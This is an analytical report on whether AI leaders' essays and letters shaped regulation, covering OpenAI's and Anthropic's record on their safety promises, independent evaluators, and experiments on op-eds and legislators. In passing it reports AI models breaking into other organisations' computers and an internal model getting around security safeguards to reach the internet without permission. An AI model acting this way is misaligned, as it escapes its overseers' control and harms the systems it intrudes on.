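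The British government changed how it framed AI more than the American government did, as in 2023. Burnham's tipping point is a plainer term for recursive self-improvement, the main fear in both the July letter and Amodei's September essay. He could have learned of it from the AI Security Institute or from Hassabis, so the essays deserve at most part of the credit. On the day of the Accord, Trump took up a term from the debate and ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He used it as praise, whereas campaigners had used it in 2025 for something that governments should prohibit. The labs took up the word "pacing", but there is little sign that American officials did.

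The evidence that the essay affected rules is weak. The Accord isn't a law, the one thing it clearly shares with the essay had been common practice or advice for years, and senators had begun work on their bills before the essay appeared. The British compact was still a proposal. This could change quickly under a new Congress, so any judgment made in December 2026 is an early one.

No government made a lab delay a model or slow its development because of these texts. OpenAI paused training immediately after the break-in, before any of the texts appeared. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but its own chief executive had promised this, so it is evidence of whether companies act on what they publish, not of influence on a government.

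The November proposals will be easier to trace in later laws than the September ones. A law requiring outside audits could have come from almost any source, but if a 2027 bill makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, its drafters very probably took the idea from Amodei.

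## Whether the authors' own companies act on what they write

The leaders of frontier labs can follow their own advice without waiting for Congress, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic have each done so in part. OpenAI asked for strict regulation in 2023, later opposed much of it, and slowed down only after its own models broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic has done more of what its chief executive recommends, some of it before an accident forced it to. But in February 2026 it dropped its potentially most costly promise, to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready.

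### Altman's texts and OpenAI's record

In February and March 2015, Altman published two blog posts called "Machine intelligence", in which he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. He suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers with no outside connection, that a person should approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and that outsiders should review parts of the code. He thanked Amodei, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu, for reading drafts. OpenAI was announced that December, with Altman as one of its founders.

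His requests in 2023 were similar. "Planning for AGI and beyond", published that February, contained the sentence about independent review that the pause letter quoted back to OpenAI. It also said that labs should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence", which proposed an international agency that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their use. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year, an idea the labs began calling "pacing" three years later.

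OpenAI lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had sent officials a paper in September 2022, arguing that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The version the European Parliament approved that month left out the wording OpenAI had objected to. Two days after "Governance of superintelligence" appeared, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He took this back the same week.

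OpenAI can reply that the essay and the lobbying were consistent. The essay proposed strict rules for future superintelligence and explicitly opposed burdens like licences and audits for weaker systems, whereas the AI Act would have covered products already on sale. This is a fair defence, though everything OpenAI was selling fell just below the essay's threshold for strict rules.

Altman's testimony to the Senate is harder to reconcile with his writing. In May 2023 he wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, and he asked for a light federal framework. By then DeepSeek had become a serious competitor and the party in power disliked regulation, but the danger he had described in 2015 had also grown. A month after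 the second hearing, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that AI's help with AI research was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2015 he had wanted a human to sign off on each step of that process, but the 2025 essay included no proposal for rules.

OpenAI also made promises that it could have kept by itself. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. "Planning for AGI and beyond" also reassured readers that OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns and that a non-profit could override commercial interests. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, although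 the non-profit kept formal control.

### Warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reproduces part of the *New York Times* investigation. Months before the July 2026 break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

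The warnings are well documented, because the *Times* saw the messages. It is less certain that better monitoring would have stopped the models. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, but recognised that it had to improve faster. The summary adds that, according to employees, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved.

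Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November essay on keeping people in control of AI, but he had helped launch Leading the Future, the political network that spent heavily against a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill. For a legislator deciding whether OpenAI wants to be regulated, the spending is better evidence than the essay, though someone can support one kind of AI law and oppose another.

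OpenAI changed course after the break-in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates a delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. These may be two pauses or two accounts of the same one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. According to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 and disclosed six incidents of worrying behaviour under a new reporting framework.

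In early November, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that humans would stay in control, as EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reported. He had written something similar in 2015. OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, also defends competition as a way to drive progress and prevent a concentration of power. Parekh points out that the essay names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI could therefore decide for itself whether it was complying.

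### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic set out its main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger protection against theft and misuse as models became more dangerous. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

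Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this promise depended on what a model could do, so the company would stop only if its safety work had fallen behind. It also promised to stop whatever its competitors did. The table lists the main changes since then.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Rewrites the thresholds in terms of capabilities, leaves more to Anthropic's judgement, and allows six months between rounds of testing where the first version allowed three | Mostly weaker |
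| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons and separate ones for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Stronger |
| May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard, so that it no longer covers some insiders | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needs it | Stronger in practice |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to stop training alone, and adds regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and more outside review | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure |

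Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had led to rushed work, and admitted finishing one round three days late. A company that can never correct its policy will probably promise very little in it, or not write one. The narrower security standard looks worse, because Anthropic adopted it about a week before it first had to meet that standard.

The February 2026 change removed the central promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for delay, but mainly when Anthropic has a large enough lead to give some of it up. Kaplan's reasoning may be correct, since everyone could be less safe if a careful lab stopped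 and careless ones overtook it. But the competition he described already existed in 2023, and a promise to act regardless of competitors is useful only if the company keeps it when competitors go ahead.

### The steps of autumn 2026

Nine months later Anthropic was delaying a model anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, sets out the measures that Amodei announced on 30 November:

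- Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones.
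- It moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including several senior people, are now following them.

Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half that lead. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving existing models and planning the next one while they wait.

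The 14-day wait is more modest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He can reasonably do less alone than he would accept under a law, but 14 days is less than a quarter of what he thinks is needed.

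Other pressures could also have led to these measures. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The government had also made Anthropic withdraw two models in June because there was a way around their safeguards, which gave the company a good commercial reason to improve its classifiers before releasing another model. Amodei's essay may have announced decisions that his staff's concerns and the June withdrawals had already made likely.

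Meanwhile, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by early December OpenAI was selling a newer model than the one it had held back. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before the essay but were up about 8% on the morning it appeared. One morning's trading proves little, but the delay didn't obviously frighten investors.

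### What outsiders can check

| Step | What an outsider can see | How well they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Who they are, and the reports they publish | Fairly well, apart from redactions |
| Pause on general releases | Whether a new model is on sale | Well, though the reason is harder to establish |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | The announcement. The original schedule was private | Poorly |
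| 14-day wait | Nothing, since it takes place inside the company | Only through evaluators with access |
| Staff moved to safety | Some job changes that people make public | Poorly |
| 18,000 security issues fixed | A total, with nothing to show how serious they were | Hardly at all |

Bringing in independent evaluators is the most important of these steps because they could check most of the others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, desks and internal software. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

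METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome this, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much of the redaction served each purpose. METR was at least free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence.

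METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August on models that might automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Constantin notes that by the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This is encouraging evidence for outside evaluation, though METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its view.

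### The charge of self-interest

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his economic argument that assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If complying cost every developer $20 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Sacks added that a big lab can spread the cost over a single family of models, but that businesses are adapting many small models for their own purposes, and that requiring an assessment of each one would be unworkable.

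How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, which very few start-ups train. Exempting small companies may not be enough, since Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them the extra burden. VandeHei and Allen instead reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. But a law that covered small models would impose the costs Sacks describes on small developers, so their reply supports part of his case.

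Karpf, by contrast, wants more regulation than Amodei does. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, partly because the proposals would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals when they get in its way, and the history of its scaling policy gives some support to that prediction.

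Karpf's strongest argument is that evaluators lack the government backing that lets bank supervisors do their job. The government places those supervisors in the banks and can impose heavy fines. By contrast, an evaluator works at a desk inside Anthropic, has the same skills as people who may earn several times as much, and will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small, is not meaningfully independent, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

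The Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. Making evaluators compulsory would not be enough, and somebody other than the lab would have to choose or at least supervise them. The law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. But Enron chose and paid Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from it, and the profession largely policed itself. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and restricting the other work they could sell to the companies they audited.

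Anthropic's own criteria deal with part of this problem. They say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems a better fit than Accenture, another of the chosen evaluators, which has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and so has more to lose by criticising it. (Accenture began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, although the two had separated before Enron collapsed.)

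### Amodei's replies

Amodei's main defence is the "Race to the Top", and his November essay describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect, but concedes that the approach works better for a company in the lead.

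There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety framework led other companies to write their own. OpenAI published a comparable one three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit that month to write one. But the British government had asked labs for such policies before the Bletchley summit, and METR's predecessor had been promoting the idea to several companies, so Anthropic's example explains only part of why other companies adopted them.

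The same competition can also lead companies to weaken their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its own promise. If labs copy each other's good practices because they compete, they will probably copy each other's exceptions too.

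Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Nobody can measure the lost revenue, but some examples are public. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research before selling it. In 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, and it refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic still took the lead in the AI race. Either caution costs AI companies less than they usually claim, or these sacrifices were fairly small.

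Some of his proposals, such as leaving room for lawsuits and stricter state laws, would also hurt Anthropic. Sacks could answer that a large company can also cope with lawsuits and 50 sets of state rules more easily than a start-up can. But if support for light rules and support for heavy rules both count as evidence of capture, no one can use the accusation to tell a self-serving proposal from any other.

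A proposal can serve its author and still be right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, fought restrictions on them for years. It supported international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The treaty that followed helped DuPont's business, and the ozone layer is recovering. Amodei's interest in a law is a good reason for legislators to read his draft suspiciously and ask who would pay for each clause, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system that designs its successor is dangerous.

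### Whether published promises last

Publishing a promise makes it somewhat harder to abandon, mainly because other people can see when it changes. Critics compared successive versions of Anthropic's policy line by line, and the company had to explain in public why it would no longer stop training unilaterally. Even so, Anthropic dropped that promise, and OpenAI didn't keep its public pledge of computing power.

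The promises that lasted were mostly either vague or easy to keep. Anthropic announced METR's new access within five weeks of committing to embedded evaluators, a step that demands little compared with delaying a model. OpenAI hasn't broken its 2023 statement that independent review might be important "at some point", because the statement set no date. A promise to stop training is clear and extremely expensive to keep, so companies face the most pressure to abandon it when it would matter.

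The law now gives published promises a little more force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer risks a fine if it departs from its own safety framework. A listed company that misleads investors about something important can also face lawsuits, so a false claim about a delay has been riskier for Anthropic since November. Both rules punish dishonesty but still let a company change its mind. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

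The 14-day wait will be seriously tested for the first time if a rival overtakes Anthropic while one of Anthropic's new models is unused. METR's staff could find out whether the company kept to the wait, but Anthropic would have a say in how much of the evidence they could publish.

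## What experiments, interviews and document counts show

Randomised experiments have found that short opinion articles change readers' views, even among people who work in policy, and that a good story can get a state legislator to click on a link about AI. These experiments avoid the main weakness of case histories, but none of them measures how a long essay by a famous author affects a law. Studies of hearings and official documents suggest that officials often mention a text without following its recommendations.

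### Why famous cases exaggerate influence

People still talk about the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA because biologists followed its recommendations. People rarely write histories of warnings that governments ignored, so a collection of famous cases makes public writing look more influential than it is.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 50 AI leaders each call for a policy in an essay, and governments later adopt a matching policy in eight cases. Someone who studies only those eight will find that the policy followed the essay every time. But if 12% of the policies would have been adopted anyway, because of incidents, lobbying or elections, about six matches would be expected without the essays. The order of events doesn't show which two are left over, and even those two may be due to chance, since eight or more matches would occur about a quarter of the time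 if the essays had no effect.

Base rates for how often policy requests become law are hard to find, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives one that is roughly relevant. US state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, and 14 of them, or about 7%, became law. If an essay made ten unrelated requests and each had a 7% chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 52%, even if the essay had no influence. Amodei's essays and the *Science* article by Bengio and his co-authors make many requests, so a single match with a later law is weak evidence of influence unless the wording is distinctive.

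Opinion can also change for reasons other than public writing. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. In 2022, 56% of 524 officials thought the government should regulate AI. By May and June 2023, 74% of 504 did, and the share among Republicans had risen from 43% to 68%. The pause letter may have contributed to the increase, but ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

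A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a text from the effect of the news, because researchers choose at random who receives the text. Both groups live through the same news, so any difference between them comes from the text or from chance. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on state legislators in the United States. In late 2021 the two researchers worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 legislators. Some received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background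 on the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about social and ethical effects.

The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar that December. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information raised it by about as much. The social and ethical version worked as well as the economic one in both parties. Engagement was much lower in legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which probably needed the information most.

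The 30% increase is relative and could be small in absolute terms. If three in every 100 legislators responded to the control email, about four would respond to a story. The response was also only a click or a webinar registration, and a member of staff may have made it. In the terms used for influence, this counts only as attention.

The experiment suggests that an anecdote can get a legislator's attention at least as well as data. Amodei used one in his 2025 article against the ban on state AI laws. But the emails in the experiment were short, came from a think tank rather than a celebrity, and arrived a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had firm opinions about AI. Legislators today might click more often if the sender were famous, or less often if they already receive many warnings about AI.

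### How far an op-ed moves its readers

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested whether signed articles change readers' minds. They used five real op-eds from newspapers and magazines, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, and kept the original layout and the author's name. All five argued for libertarian policies, and none was about AI.

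The experiment included 3,571 members of the public, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A second group consisted of 2,181 professionals with some connection to policy, including journalists, law professors, congressional staff, lobbyists and bankers. Each person saw one op-ed or none, then answered questions on all the topics. The table shows the change in opinion on the op-ed's own topic, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary.

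| Op-ed's argument | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Users should pay for railways and other infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The United States should adopt a flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Vouchers should replace government health care for veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street brings real benefits | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Politicians are bullying climate sceptics | 0.28 | Not tested |
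| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The averages come from *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a later list of corrections that leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.52 would move someone from the middle of the range past about 20% of other people, and the professionals' shift of 0.28 would move them past about 11%.

The effects lasted longer than the researchers had expected. About half of the initial effect had faded after ten days, but among the public it had hardly declined further by day 30. Republicans changed their views more than Democrats did, as one might expect with libertarian articles, but Democrats also changed theirs.

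This is encouraging for essayists because it shows that people who follow politics for a living can change their minds after a few minutes' reading. The effect is probably much smaller outside an experiment. The researchers gave participants an article to read, whereas most officials never open a given essay. Participants also saw no reply to the article. In 2023, an official who read the extinction statement could read Andreessen's attack on such fears a week later. Two equally persuasive articles on opposite sides might leave a reader roughly where they started. There are also a great many articles. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that paid for the experiment, published 944 op-eds in 2015 alone.

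Coppock and colleagues also cite earlier research in which newspaper articles changed some attitudes in the laboratory but hardly any in the field, where only one of 17 reported outcomes was an attitude that clearly shifted. They point out that many people in field experiments may never have read the articles, a problem essayists also face.

The sample of professionals is another weakness. The researchers invited 32,498 people, and about 7% took part. People who agree to read an article for a survey may be more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation. Two of the three researchers worked at Cato, and its scholars had written four of the five op-eds. But the researchers had registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato had agreed that they could publish whatever they found.

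The fifth op-ed, on the flat tax, was by Rand Paul, a senator who was running for president. He was the closest the experiment came to a famous author, and his op-ed had the smallest effect on professionals by the measure in the table. But on a single question about the flat tax, it moved them by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, which is unlikely to be chance. With only one such article, we can't separate the effect of the author's fame from that of the subject, and professionals may have had firmer views on tax. To measure the effect of an author's name, researchers would have to show the same text to different readers under different names, such as Amodei's and an unknown engineer's.

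The op-eds were also much shorter than Amodei's essays. The public spent two to four minutes on each op-ed, while *The Adolescence of Technology*, at about 20,000 words, takes well over an hour to read. A longer text can give more reasons, but far fewer people will finish it, and many officials will know it only from a newspaper summary or a colleague. The results of an experiment on op-eds may therefore apply fairly well to Amodei's articles in *The New York Times* but poorly to his essays.

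### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 letters said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

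People who saw the headlines about catastrophe rated AI's ability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines reduced the impact people expected from present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop. The paper's title claims slightly more than these mixed results justify, but its main conclusion about the public is probably right.

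The experiments don't address the critics' second complaint, that extinction warnings crowd present harms off the official agenda. This could happen even if public opinion stayed the same. A survey respondent can worry about both rogue AI and biased hiring software, but a minister with one adviser on AI, or a committee with time for six hearings, has to choose. Researchers would have to study ministers' diaries, budgets and committee schedules to find out whether the warnings have this effect.

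Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support, even if they persuade prime ministers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public campaigns because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team includes people from campaign organisations, who have practical experience of the problem but also an interest in promoting their own advice.

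An author may therefore have to choose which audience to write for. The extinction statement gave European leaders a sentence to quote, but a politician who needs votes may find an essay about jobs more useful.

### Whose words Congress repeats

Researchers have also looked for influence in what officials say. Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers who emailed the legislators, compared public posts about AI with those of members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. His study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), covers about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts on AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*. He used keyword lists to sort them into three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

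Congress posted about AI 6.66 times in an average week. In weeks when the public posted unusually often (one standard deviation above normal), Congress posted about 1.5 more times, an increase of 22%. When *The New York Times* published unusually often, the increase was 13%. Congress's posts increased public posts by only about 2%.

The link was clear for posts about innovation (20%), weaker for ethics (13%, which could be chance) and practically absent for international competition. Yet Congress's use of the ethics frame grew most, from almost nothing to about half of its posts on AI. Something other than the volume of public posts must have driven much of that growth. Academics, campaigners and their published warnings are obvious candidates, but Schiff's method can't test them individually.

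He is cautious about claiming causation, since the public and Congress may have been responding to the same events in the same week. "The public" here means people who used #AI in their posts, many of whom probably worked in the industry. The sample is also small, with 1,477 posts over three years, or fewer than three for each seat in Congress. A famous author's post would have counted the same as any other, so the study doesn't measure the effect of fame.

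Adopting a frame is also much easier than writing a rule. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* finds that broad statements about ethics in US AI policy often failed to become specific proposals, and that experts still dominated the proposals that were made. Schiff, its author, suggests that some ethical solutions weren't technically feasible or politically acceptable. These findings fit the history of the 2023 letters.

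### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Russell and Marcus. Leach reports that 21 people testified but elsewhere counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, so the industry's exact share is uncertain. Leach also lists Bengio and Marcus as partly from the industry, although both wanted much stricter rules for it.

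Leach identified three recurring ideas: AI will bring huge benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead. Some of the senators' statements were less cautious than the witnesses'. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

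Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry. The quotations show that the two groups agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive telling the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker had used it at the first hearing, so he can't have got it from that testimony. To establish influence, Leach would need to know what the senators believed before the hearings.

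The study contains a rare example of a legislator responding to one of the open letters. At the second hearing, Blumenthal, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, mentioned that some experts had written in favour of a pause, and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified that day. Blumenthal still favoured regulation, so his remark isn't evidence that the letter failed completely. Some of its signatories had told interviewers that they never expected a pause either.

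### What reaches regulators on paper

When a US federal agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a written comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They cut 13,698 comments to 2,664, mainly by removing those under two pages, and used language models to extract the evidence each remaining comment cited.

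For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and businesses mostly cited websites. The researchers had some reason to expect the opposite, that companies would overwhelm regulators with technical material.

Preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research. Tran and colleagues compare this with a count by Suh and Byrne, who found that preprints' share of citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. People who write about AI policy don't wait for peer review, so the lack of it alone wouldn't stop them from citing an essay on a personal website. But AI researchers publish most of their work as preprints first, so the increase may reflect how the field publishes more than a new willingness to cite informal writing. Preprints are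 also still research, with data and methods that others can check.

Neither count shows how often officials or commenters cite essays by famous people. Tran and colleagues would have put an essay by Amodei or Andreessen under "websites", along with news articles, company blogs and social media posts. Searching their collection for the titles of the best-known essays would be an easy way to learn who uses them as evidence.

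Commenters commonly cited their own organisation's material, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis produced 55% of these citations. The 38 included companies and trade associations, but also civil society groups and universities. An organisation that publishes an essay and then cites it to a regulator makes one opinion look like two sources.

The study doesn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the requests never led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies have to show that they considered the comments they received, so they often cite arguments they are about to reject. An official citation is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it looks,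 and the same is true when a prime minister quotes an open letter in a speech.

A survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. By that standard, Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was much better suited to its readers than *Machines of Loving Grace*. However, the officials were describing their own habits, and few regulators would admit to preferring stories over data.

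### Influence in private

Phone calls and private dinners usually leave no public record, unlike tweets, hearings and comments, so interviews are one of the few ways to study them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture US regulation. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

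Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, and 13 named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten named influence over academic research and nine named control over information. Seven named the status of company leaders, and seven named influence through the media.

A famous author's essay could work through several of these channels at once, by putting a subject on the agenda, attracting press coverage and adding to the author's status, which makes officials more willing to take a meeting. If so, the essay's main contribution may be to get its author meetings with officials, where the author can begin lobbying. Hogarth's appointment and Amodei's invitations to testify are both consistent with this, although both men had other qualifications.

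The numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, not measures of its strength. Interviewing seventeen experts is enough to produce a good list of possibilities but not to rank them, and an expert who worries about corporate power will probably notice more of it. The interviews also can't separate the effect of an essay from the effect of its author's lobbying.

### Why nobody can easily run the direct test

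Congress is too small for an experiment that reliably measures whether an essay changes lawmakers' support for its proposals. A researcher could send a new essay to a random half of the 535 offices and see whether those offices later supported more of its proposals. Suppose that 7% of offices would support a matching bill anyway, and that the essay raised this share by 30%, to about 9%, the same relative increase that the stories produced in state legislators' clicks. About 24 of the offices that received the essay would then support the bill, compared with 19 of the others, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

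The better known an author is, the harder it is to find officials who can serve as a comparison. Offices that didn't receive Amodei's essay would soon read about it in the newspapers, so both groups would know its argument. A test is more practical with a little-known author and several thousand state legislators, but its results might not apply to the people whose essays get the most attention.
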